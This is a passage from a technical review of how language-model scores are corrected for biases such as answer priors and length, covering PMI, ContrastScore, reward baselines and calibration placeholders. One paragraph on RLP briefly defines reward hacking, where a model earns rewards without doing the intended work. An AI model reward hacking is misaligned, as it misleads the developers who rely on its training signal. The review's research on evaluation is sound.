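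The result is also sensitive to $\lambda$. Suppose the main judge gives a 4 twice the probability of a 5, while the assistant gives a 4 sixteen times the probability of a 5. The corrected odds still favor a 4 by about 1.5 to 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, but they favor a 5 by 8 to 1 with $\lambda = 1$.

Most of the values Fujinuma selected were 0.1 or lower, but for Qwen2.5 7B grading relevance on the 2–6 scale, the search selected 1.0, and the correlation fell from 0.398 to 0.134. Tuning on only ten articles can evidently produce a value that makes the grading worse. In a broader test on BigGen-Bench, the average correlation rose from 0.500 to 0.517 for Qwen 14B and from 0.349 to 0.352 for Llama 8B.

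### Contrasting a larger and a smaller model

A related method corrects the likelihood of the graded text itself. Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, give the same prompt and text to a larger and a smaller model from one family, then compare the probabilities of each token:

$$\mathrm{ContrastScore}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \big| P_{\rm large}(y_t) - \gamma P_{\rm small}(y_t) \big|.$$

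Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. ContrastScore sets $\gamma = 0.1$ and, unlike the other corrections, subtracts before taking the logarithm. Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1. A log-ratio would score both tokens 0. ContrastScore takes the logarithms of 0.81 and 0.09, so the first token scores higher.

The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with human ratings on SummEval, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between score and rating is to a straight line.

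| Score | Llama, 8B and 3B | Qwen, 7B and 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 0.457 | 0.442 |
| Average of the two models' probabilities | 0.474 | 0.453 |
| Log-ratio of the two models | 0.429 | 0.435 |
| ContrastScore | 0.498 | 0.470 |

On translations graded without a reference, ContrastScore raised the average correlation from 0.566 to 0.572 for Llama and from 0.540 to 0.567 for Qwen. A pair of Qwen models with 3B and 0.5B parameters also beat the 7B model on both tasks and processed at least 1.5 times as many texts per second.

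Wang and colleagues attribute the log-ratio's poor results to its form. But the log-ratio also subtracts the smaller model's score in full, while ContrastScore subtracts only a tenth of the smaller model's probability. A log-ratio with a small $\lambda$, like most of those Fujinuma selected, might have done better, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the weight.

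The absolute value can also reverse the correction. In one example, the larger model gave the word "logo" in a good translation a probability of 0.0005, and the smaller model gave it 0.066. The formula combined these into about 0.006, which raised the translation to first place, where human raters had also put it. The score rose because the smaller model gave the word a higher probability, although the method's stated purpose is to counteract that model's weaknesses. The score also becomes extremely low when the two terms nearly cancel. If the larger model gives a token 0.01 and the smaller one gives it 0.1, the weighted difference is zero and the score is minus infinity.

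ContrastScore reduced the likelihood bias that Ohi and colleagues defined. With Llama 8B and 3B, the bias score on summaries fell to 0.240, from 0.381 for the 8B model alone. Longer summaries still tended to score higher, but the correlation between score and length fell from 0.344 to 0.201. On translations, where longer texts already tended to score lower, the correlation became more negative, going from −0.500 to −0.632.

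### The length penalty in translation metrics

Metrics trained to grade translations can also penalize length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied metrics that work without a reference translation. Some were trained on human ratings, and others were language models that list a translation's errors. The researchers took professional translations they considered error-free and extended each passage from one segment to five, with one or two sentences per segment. An unbiased metric would give every version about the same score.

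All six metrics gave lower scores to the longer passages in all ten languages. On a 100-point scale, where a minor error costs 4 points, the average drop for a language ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points. Scores from MetricX-24, a trained metric from Google, fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points.

The pattern was different when the researchers compared short and long translations of the same source, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX-24 scored the shorter version higher in 56.4% of pairs translated out of English and 51.9% of pairs translated into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded by listing errors, did so in 40.6% and 42.2% of pairs, so it favored the longer version. A metric can therefore penalize additional content and still give a higher score to a wordier translation of the same content.

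Zhang and colleagues trace the penalty in MetricX-24 to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. The metric could learn to predict more errors for any long text. To test this explanation, they trained a version to predict error points per unit of length, which in the human ratings hardly depends on length. When grading, they multiplied the prediction by the text's length to get the total.

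This version's scores fell less steeply on passages longer than three segments, and its results on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original's. Larger versions of MetricX-24, trained on the same data, were not consistently less biased. Both results support the explanation that the training data caused the penalty. The adjustment resembles length normalization, but it changes what the metric learns and leaves the final score on its original scale.

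### Subtraction as a training reward

Developers can also use likelihood to reward a model for good reasoning, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did with the log-probability of a reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use a similar reward and subtract a baseline from it. The model writes its reasoning $z$ and an answer. The method then swaps that answer for the reference $y^*$ and averages the probabilities of the reference tokens:

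$$r(z) = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} P(y^*_i \mid x, z, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1}).$$

The same calculation without any reasoning serves as the counter-hypothesis and gives a baseline $r_0$. The reward is $r(z) - r_0$, clipped to $[0, 1]$. Suppose the reference tokens have an average probability of 0.5 without reasoning. Reasoning that raises this to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.3, and reasoning that lowers it to 0.3 gets 0. Subtracting the baseline removes the part of the score that comes from an easy question or a predictable reference answer.

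Averaging probabilities also limits the effect of one unlikely word. Yu and colleagues give an example of three reference tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with each part of the method removed in turn and tested it on two sets of science and mathematics problems.

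| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Without the no-reasoning baseline | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Without filtering out questions whose rewards vary little | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average probability | 33.5% | 34.2% |

The baseline added 2.7 and 2.4 points on the two tests, while averaging the probabilities added about 22 points on each. On seven benchmarks, the full method averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based checker of final answers and 40.9% for the original model.

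The baseline helped even though it is the same for every attempt at a question and, as in the flipped COPA test, can't change which attempt ranks highest. If training uses only the differences between attempts at the same question, the baseline can matter only through the reward's lower limit, which gives zero to every attempt that made the reference less likely. If training also uses the absolute size of the reward, the baseline keeps a model from getting credit just because a question is easy.

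Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply the idea to ordinary text, with no questions or reference answers. At a chosen position, the model writes a short thought $c$ before predicting the next token $x_t$. The reward is

$$r(c) = \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log P_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text, $\theta$ is the current model and $\phi$ is a slowly updated average of its past versions. Like the implicit reward in direct preference optimization, this is a log-ratio between two models, but here the thought is also missing from the baseline. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals the improvement in prediction, measured by cross-entropy.

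The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B this way and compared it with a copy that continued ordinary training on the same text. Across a set of mathematics and science tests, the RLP model averaged 36.0% and the copy averaged 30.9%. After the same further training, they averaged 42.5% and 39.9%. These comparisons measure the whole method, including the practice in writing thoughts, so they don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

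The published equations imply that the baseline has no effect on what the model learns. RLP samples several thoughts at each position and trains on how far each thought's reward is above or below the average reward. The baseline is the same for every thought at that position, so it cancels. For example, if two thoughts give the next token log-probabilities of −1 and −3, their rewards are 1 above and 1 below the average whether the baseline is −2 or −10.

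Training compares each thought only with the other thoughts sampled at the same position, so the baseline cancels. Updating it slowly therefore can't help prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline is still useful for monitoring, because it shows whether a thought helped compared with not thinking.

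## Whether the prior is noise or part of the answer's merit

PMI gives an answer no credit for being common. This helps if common answers are no more likely to be right than rare ones, but hurts if common answers are right more often. Bayes' rule gives the exact condition, which depends as much on how people built the test as on the language model.

### When dividing by the prior is exact

Let $b(y)$ be the chance that option $y$ is the right one before anyone reads the question. By Bayes' rule, its chance of being right afterwards is proportional to $b(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, where $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the question given its answer. PMI ranks options by $P(x \mid y)$, so apart from a constant that is the same for every option,

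$$\log P(y \text{ is right} \mid x) = \mathrm{PMI}(x, y) + \log b(y).$$

If the options are equally likely beforehand, the last term doesn't affect the ranking, and PMI gives the best possible one. This also requires the model's $P(x \mid y)$ to hold for the test, meaning that each answer goes with the same questions there as in ordinary text. If $b(y)$ is instead proportional to $P(y)$, the right-hand side is the raw likelihood score plus a constant, and subtracting any of the prior can only make the ranking worse.

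In many tests, the prior is probably partly noise and partly merit. If $b(y)$ is proportional to $P(y)^{\kappa}$, the best score is $\mathrm{PMI} + \kappa \log P(y)$, which is the log-likelihood minus a share $\lambda = 1 - \kappa$ of the log prior. *Coherence boosting* fitted an average weight of 0.73 for the largest GPT-3. On this reading, common answers were right somewhat more often than rare ones, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in their frequency in text.

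Suppose a correct, common answer has a prior probability of 0.2 and a probability of 0.6 given the question, while a wrong, rare answer has a prior of 0.00001 and a probability of 0.001 given the question. Dividing each answer's probability given the question by its prior yields 3 for the common answer and 100 for the rare one, so PMI selects the wrong answer. These ratios also mean that the question is about 33 times as probable given the rare answer as given the common one. PMI is therefore the better rule only if the common answer is less than 33 times as likely as the rare one to be right before the question is seen. Under the model's priors, it is 20,000 times as likely.

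The true factor depends on where the wrong options come from. Suppose the test writers draw them at random from the right answers to other questions. If answers $a$ and $b$ have frequencies $p(a)$ and $p(b)$, the chance that $a$ is the right option and $b$ the wrong one is $p(a)\,p(b)$, the same as the chance of the reverse. The two options are then equally likely to be right before one reads the question, however common either is. The more common option is usually right if the test writers choose wrong options evenly from a dictionary, and usually wrong if they write familiar-sounding ones to catch people who guess.

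### The three datasets where PMI does poorly

The question-free baseline from Holtzman and colleagues ranks options by the prior alone, so it helps show whether the prior is noise or part of the answer's merit. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on the three datasets where PMI was not consistently the best method, and on ARC-Challenge for comparison.

| Dataset | Guessing | Question-free | Raw | Length-normalized | PMI |
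|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 37.8% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |

On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the prior alone did much better than guessing, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. On OpenBookQA, where PMI gained the most, the prior alone did much worse than guessing. The pattern has exceptions, such as COPA, where the prior alone beat guessing by six points and PMI still improved on raw scoring by four.

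ARC provides the cleanest comparison because its two parts, Easy and Challenge, both contain school science questions. A question went into the Challenge part only if two simple systems, one based on retrieval and one on word co-occurrence, both got it wrong. The Easy part therefore keeps the questions whose right answers are familiar phrases. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock answers there, such as the statement that clouds form when ocean water evaporates and then condenses. PMI lowered the score by ten points on the Easy part and raised it by five on the Challenge part.

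Later models show the same split. *OLMES* compared four scoring methods on 15 base models. PMI was the best method for all of the models on OpenBookQA, two-thirds of them on ARC-Challenge, and none of them on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), a study of training methods, still uses PMI for OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge but divides the log-likelihood by character count for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag.

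HellaSwag's right endings come from existing text, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, the wrong endings are on topic, but people judge them incorrect or implausible. One example is an instruction to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the test depends more on whether an ending makes sense by itself than on how well it fits the scene. The prior measures whether an ending makes sense by itself, so PMI removes much of what separates right endings from wrong ones.

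Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 validation questions, and it found badly implausible wording among the wrong endings of 85.1% of them. When they removed the scene from the prompt, an average of 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. The model OLMo 2 32B was right about 87% of the time with the scene and 65% without it.

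Length normalization removes some of the length penalty but keeps the ending's plausibility in the score, which may explain its lead of almost 24 points over PMI. It also favors long endings. With averaged scores, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got 72% of questions right when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. But Chizhov and colleagues found that the right ending was the longest in only 23% of questions, so this bias can't explain the lead.

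Whether PMI's lower score on HellaSwag is a mistake depends on what the test is for. The dataset is supposed to measure commonsense reasoning about a scene, so Chizhov and colleagues regard it as a defect if a model can choose the right ending without seeing the scene. On that view, PMI removes a confound, even though it agrees less often with the answer key. An evaluator grading the quality of text would want to keep the information PMI removes. For example, one wrong ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", which is bad writing whatever came before it.

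BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%. The question-free baseline also gives the same answer every time, but which answer depends on the model. For six of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, it was the more common answer, and PMI lowered the accuracy of all six by 0.8 to 11.3 points. For the other two, it was the less common answer, and PMI raised one model's accuracy by 1.5 points and left the other's unchanged.

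On BoolQ, the prior was a preference for one word, and in six models that preference happened to match the answer key. Holtzman and colleagues argue that the questions needed more reasoning than these models could manage, in which case a fixed preference would strongly influence the result. BoolQ is therefore poor evidence that the prior is part of an answer's merit.

### Questions that compete for an answer

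Even with a perfect model, an answer can have a high prior because its wording is common or because it answers many questions. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe and colleagues object that PMI penalizes answers in both cases. For any one answer, the probabilities $P(x \mid y)$ of all possible questions sum to one, so an answer that fits many questions must divide that probability among them, which lowers its PMI on each.

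For example, suppose "water" is the answer to 1,000 equally common questions, so that each has a probability of 0.001 given "water". If the model gives one of them, "What do plants take in through their roots?", a probability of 0.01 given "dew", PMI ranks "dew" above "water" because the question is ten times as probable given "dew".

A defender of PMI can reply that Bayes' rule requires this penalty when the options are equally likely to be correct beforehand. If "water" is as often a wrong option as a right one, its popularity is no reason to choose it. The error in the example comes from the 0.01, which should be closer to zero because "dew" is a poor answer.

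I think this reply is correct but incomplete. PMI caps the score of a popular answer, so a small error in the probability of a rare answer is enough for the rare answer to outscore it. Language models are least reliable when estimating the probabilities of rare answers.

The defender can also cite Wiegreffe and colleagues' own experiments, in which PMI almost always raised accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, so the penalty rarely outweighed the benefits. But those experiments included none of the three datasets above. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that the GPT-3 team, using a similar ratio, found an improvement on the validation questions of only 5 of 17 datasets.

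### Length as a sign of content

Judges of free text raise the same problem with length. A long reply may win because the judge likes length, or because the reply contains more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate these explanations. They studied the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a baseline response, and assumed that the quality a judge sees is a sum of two parts:

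$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

*Desirability*, $D$, covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. *Information mass*, $H$, is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length.

GPT-4 wrote both the responses and the baseline for 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and also judged them. In the first experiment, the researchers varied desirability through prompts while keeping information mass about the same. Biased, illogical and toxic responses won far less than half the time, and responses written to be logical won more than half. Pasting the same response three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the amount of information. Detailed responses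 won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%.

The triple-paste result shows that this judge didn't reward length regardless of content, although repetition is such an obvious fault that it could hide a mild preference for length. The experiments show that each of the two parts can change the win rate, but they don't test the assumption that the parts are additive.

Hu and colleagues created *AdapAlpaca* to compare responses of similar length. It has five sets of baseline responses, ranging from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compares each response with a baseline in the same range. They also collected human votes. The table includes the *length-controlled* win rate, an existing correction that fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the length term.

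| Responses | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People disliked the concise responses even more than the judge did. The regression removed a preference that people share, so it moved the judge's win rates further from the human votes in all three rows. It may have removed merit, or people may have a length bias too, and we can't tell which from the votes.

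With matched lengths, the judge and the human voters differed by only about one point. But matching also removes the credit a response would get for covering more than a shorter one, and the user sometimes wanted that coverage.

Length matching is more informative about models trained with direct preference optimization, which tend to write longer replies. For three sizes of Tülu 2, this training raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points and the length-matched win rate by 3.2 to 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained when length could contribute little.

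### Removing length effects at fixed correctness

Suppose a judge's score is $m + s\ell$, where $m$ is merit, $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words and $s$ is the unwanted effect of length. If longer answers tend to be better, with merit rising by an average of $c$ per hundred words, the score rises by an average of $c + s$ per hundred words. A correction that removes this entire trend removes $c$ along with $s$. With $c = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$, three-quarters of what it removes is merit. Comparing answers of equal merit but different lengths isolates $s$.

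Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) adopt this approach for explicit reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They aim to remove the effect of length on reward only when correctness is fixed, so that a reward model never prefers a wrong answer just because the right one is longer or shorter.

They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, whose answers a program can check. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the original and expanded correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

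To make the correction, the researchers average the reward model's internal representations of the long correct solutions, subtract the average for the short ones, and treat the difference as a "length direction". They then remove the part of every response's representation along that direction. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Short, before | Long, before | Short, after | Long, after |
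|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, was no better than chance on short solutions. Its 83.7% on long ones came from a preference for length, which the correction removed. The four newer models were biased toward short solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to over-correction by developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

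The correction cut the AllenAI model's gap between short and long solutions from 25.0 points to 6.4. But on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the correlation between the model's rewards and response length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. An evaluator who wanted rewards unrelated to length would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse.

The correction seems to have removed little information about merit from the scores. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

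Correctness is only part of merit, however. A solution padded to almost three times its length may be a worse explanation, so some of the newer models' penalty may have been deserved. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. For an essay or a piece of advice, an evaluator would first need another way to identify responses of equal merit.

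## What the baseline must share with the score for subtraction to work

Even when people agree on what counts as merit, a correction can fail because the evaluator subtracts the wrong baseline. The *baseline* is the score under the counter-hypothesis, and it has to contain the same bias as the original score and little else. A simple model shows what goes wrong otherwise and helps explain why changing the baseline has sometimes turned a gain into a loss.

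### The algebra of cancellation

Suppose an answer's score $s$ is the sum of its merit $m$, a bias $b$ and random noise $\varepsilon$. The baseline $r$ contains a share $k$ of that bias, a share $c$ of the merit, a bias $d$ of its own and noise $\eta$:

$$s = m + b + \varepsilon, \qquad r = kb + cm + d + \eta.$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ times the baseline gives

$$s - \lambda r = (1-\lambda c)\,m + (1-\lambda k)\,b - \lambda d + (\varepsilon - \lambda\eta).$$

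The ideal case is $\lambda k = 1$ with $c = d = 0$, which leaves merit and noise.

Suppose a right answer has $m = 2$ and, perhaps because its wording is rare, $b = -3$, while a wrong answer has $m = 1$ and $b = 0$. The table gives their scores with $\lambda = 1$ and no noise.

| What the baseline contains | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | −1 | 1 |
| All the bias ($k=1$, $c=0$) | 2 | 1 |
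| Half the bias ($k=0.5$, $c=0$) | 0.5 | 1 |
| All the bias and half the merit ($k=1$, $c=0.5$) | 1 | 0.5 |
| All the bias and all the merit ($k=1$, $c=1$) | 0 | 0 |
| All the bias, plus $d=1.5$ on the right answer | 0.5 | 1 |

When the baseline contains all the merit, subtracting it leaves scores that are perfectly balanced but contain no information. They would still pass a check that tests only for bias.

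Noise makes partial leakage of merit costly too. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two noise terms, the corrected score's noise has variance

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_\eta^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_\varepsilon\sigma_\eta.$$

Suppose both terms are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the baseline contains all the bias and none of the merit, the right answer ranks first 84% of the time. If it also contains half the merit, this falls to 69%.

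Raising $\lambda$ to 2 would make up for a baseline with only half the score's bias, but it would multiply the original noise variance by five, compared with two at $\lambda = 1$. If the noise terms are equally large and $\lambda = 1$, subtraction reduces noise only when their correlation is above 0.5. These effects on noise are derived from the algebra, not measured.

Contextual calibration reuses one baseline for every item, so in practice any error in measuring it acts like $d$. Averaging over several placeholders reduces the error only if the placeholders produce different errors.

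A $\lambda$ that is too large can also go unnoticed. With $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the right answer in the example scores 5 and the wrong one 1, so the order is still correct. If the wrong answer had the rare wording instead, the right answer would score 2 and the wrong one 4. A test whose right answers mostly have the rare wording therefore can't reveal over-correction. OpenBookQA is close to such a test, because its right answers tend to be improbable strings.

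The effect of $\lambda$ on accuracy is well documented. *Coherence boosting* reports fitted weights, and Zhou and colleagues report per-task results for batch calibration. Fitting the weight to labelled examples raised the smaller PaLM 2's accuracy from 75.0% to 83.9% on CommitmentBank and from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, but lowered it from 84.1% to 82.7% on RTE.

The other terms are harder to isolate. Experiments usually measure how accuracy changes with the baseline but don't measure $k$, $c$ or $d$, so attributing a result to one term is partly inference.

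### When "N/A" looks like evidence

The clearest case of a baseline adding bias comes from QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If it does, the label is "entailment". Contextual calibration replaces both the question and the sentence with "N/A". Zhou and colleagues argue that the model may then predict entailment because the two strings match. A real question and sentence aren't identical, so the preference belongs to $d$.

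Suppose the placeholders give "entailment" a probability of 90%, and a real pair whose correct label is "entailment" gives it 80%. Dividing the pair's probabilities by the placeholders' gives 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for "entailment" and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for "not entailment", so calibration changes the prediction from the correct label to "not entailment".

The table shows accuracy with one worked example per label, averaged over five sets of examples.

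| Test and model | Raw | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, PaLM 2-S | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| QNLI, PaLM 2-L | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% |
| CommitmentBank, PaLM 2-S | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| CommitmentBank, PaLM 2-L | 92.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 93.2% |

On QNLI, contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 24 points, to not far above chance. Calibrating with random words from the task also worked badly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental relations between such strings and the worked examples.

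The larger model gained five points from the same placeholder. Batch calibration improved the smaller model by only about one point but the larger one by 23. This suggests that the smaller model had little bias to remove, so a faulty baseline could only make it worse. The larger model had a lot of bias, and "N/A" achieved about a fifth of the gain from batch calibration.

The loss of accuracy is therefore well established, but the explanation for it is less certain. Zhou and colleagues say the calibrated predictions are biased toward entailment, but dividing by a baseline that favors entailment should push predictions away from it. They also expect matching placeholders to cause problems in paraphrase detection, yet contextual calibration raised the smaller model's accuracy on both paraphrase tests, from 66.4% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 63.9% to 65.6% on QQP. It lowered the larger model's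 accuracy on both by about one point.

Zhao and colleagues had already recorded a similar loss. With no worked examples in the prompt, contextual calibration cut GPT-2's accuracy on CommitmentBank from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The same correction helped the largest GPT-3 on that test, so an evaluator can't tell from the placeholder alone whether the correction will help.

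Some labels reasonably describe an empty input. *LAMPO* (2024), a paper on classifying texts into ordered categories, points out that a model given "N/A" naturally assigns some probability to "neutral", "non-hate" or "non-offensive". Dividing by that probability penalizes these labels on every real text. This argument is about what the method assumes and doesn't establish how much the penalty reduces accuracy.

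### No placeholder is best everywhere

The placeholders that Zhao and colleagues tried on SST-2 ranked differently on AG News, where the prompt had no worked examples.

| Placeholder | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, averaged | 79.0% | 66.5% |

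"abc" did better than "N/A" on SST-2 and worse on AG News. The averaged baseline was near the top on both, but Zhao and colleagues had picked that combination because it did best on AG News, so its result on SST-2 is the fairer test.

*Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) selects placeholders without labelled data, using a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows another to favour those that the answer format follows naturally. This further improved results with RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in masked words. The paper suggests that a model may represent ill-fitting placeholders erratically, which in the algebra would mean a noisier baseline.

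### Merit in the baseline

A baseline model can be too good. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored responses by the log-ratio between two existing language models, neither of which had to be the other's reference model in training. The paper tested 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, measuring how often each pair's log-ratio ranked a good response above a bad one.

Accuracy rose with the gap between the two models' scores on a separate chatbot benchmark. When the gap was close to zero, accuracy was about 50%, or chance. A near-zero gap is the closest match to the case of $k = 1$ and $c = 1$, because two equally good models carry mostly the same information about quality, and subtraction removes it. Fujinuma's results with a weak and a strong assistant judge follow the same pattern.

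The reference model that theory recommends wasn't the best baseline either. Xu and colleagues examined models trained by several rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's model as its reference. Subtracting the score of the original base model gave better rankings than subtracting that of the actual reference. One likely reason is that log-ratios add up:

$$\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0} = \log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}} + \dots + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

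Subtracting the base model's score keeps what the model learned in every stage of training, while subtracting the previous round's score keeps only what it learned in the last stage.

Xu and colleagues advise taking both models from the same family. In the algebra, an unrelated model would probably share less of the bias and add more of its own. But all 221 pairs came from within one family, so the experiments don't test this advice.

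### When the reference model is missing

Leaving out the reference model shows how much the subtraction contributes. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, did this with DPO models trained on four preference datasets and also tested explicit reward models trained on the same data.

| Training data | Implicit reward | Without reference | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
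| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Removing the reference reduced performance by 6 to 14 points. With the reference, the implicit reward beat the explicit models, which it did not do in most of the comparisons by Lin and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues. *RewardBench* (2024) also found clear losses without the reference. It notes that some developers don't document which reference model they used, so an evaluator may be unable to compute the intended baseline.

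Yet *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics when the reference was removed. An implicit reward based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the best of 64 solutions written by each of three models. With the reference, accuracy for the three models was 28.8%, 57.0% and 72.2%. Removing it only at the grading stage gave 27.8%, 57.6% and 73.2%. Removing it from training as well gave 25.6%, 58.2% and 74.0%.

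The difference probably comes from how much bias there was to remove. *RM-Bench* has three versions of each response (short, long, and long with formatting) and compares every correct version with every incorrect one. In its chat questions, the short versions average 40 tokens and the long ones more than 350. One model's solutions to the same problem are likely to be much more alike in length and style, so the baseline has less bias to cancel.

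The mathematics results also suggest that the reference's score partly reflected merit. Used alone, the reference averaged 45.8% across the three models and several candidate counts, close to the 46.6% to 46.9% averaged by three published explicit reward models. The full implicit reward averaged 50.4%. Subtracting the reference may therefore have removed some useful information along with any bias.

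### Biases that change with the question

Gundem and colleagues showed with reversed sentiment scores that a fixed baseline can't correct errors that vary from input to input. If a model scores "Positive" one point too high on long reviews and one point too low on equally common short ones, the average bias is zero, so subtracting the baseline corrects neither error.

PMI's baseline changes with the answer but not with the question. A reference model reads both, so it can share biases that appear only with certain questions. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these options in training. They trained one seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with three rewards, tuning $\beta$ separately for each:

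- With the reference model's score for the response to the same prompt as the baseline, as in ordinary DPO, the trained model scored 16.3 on AlpacaEval 2.
- With the reference model's score for the response without the prompt, as in PMI, it scored 13.6.
- With no baseline, it scored 12.8, and its replies were about twice as long as with DPO.

We would expect this order if some of the bias depends on the prompt. But the benchmark measures the trained model's outputs rather than the accuracy of its reward, and the reference also keeps training stable. Liu and colleagues favor stability as the explanation.

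They also replaced the usual reference, a copy of the model before training, with stronger models. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each choice.

| Model trained | Before training | Own copy | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Llama 3 70B was by far the strongest reference, but the Mistral model did better with a reference from its own family. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, did better with Llama 3. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 ended up worse than before training, and its output degenerated at low values of $\beta$. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be compatible with the model being trained. Two models and two alternative references are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that the choice of reference can determine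 whether training helps.

### Errors that cancel without going away

If two models share a misconception and both make a false statement ten times as probable as the true one, their log-ratio is the same for both statements. The corrected score looks unbiased, but it can't identify the true statement. This follows from the algebra, and studies of DPO have measured a related problem, the mismatch between the implicit reward's ranking and the trained model's own.

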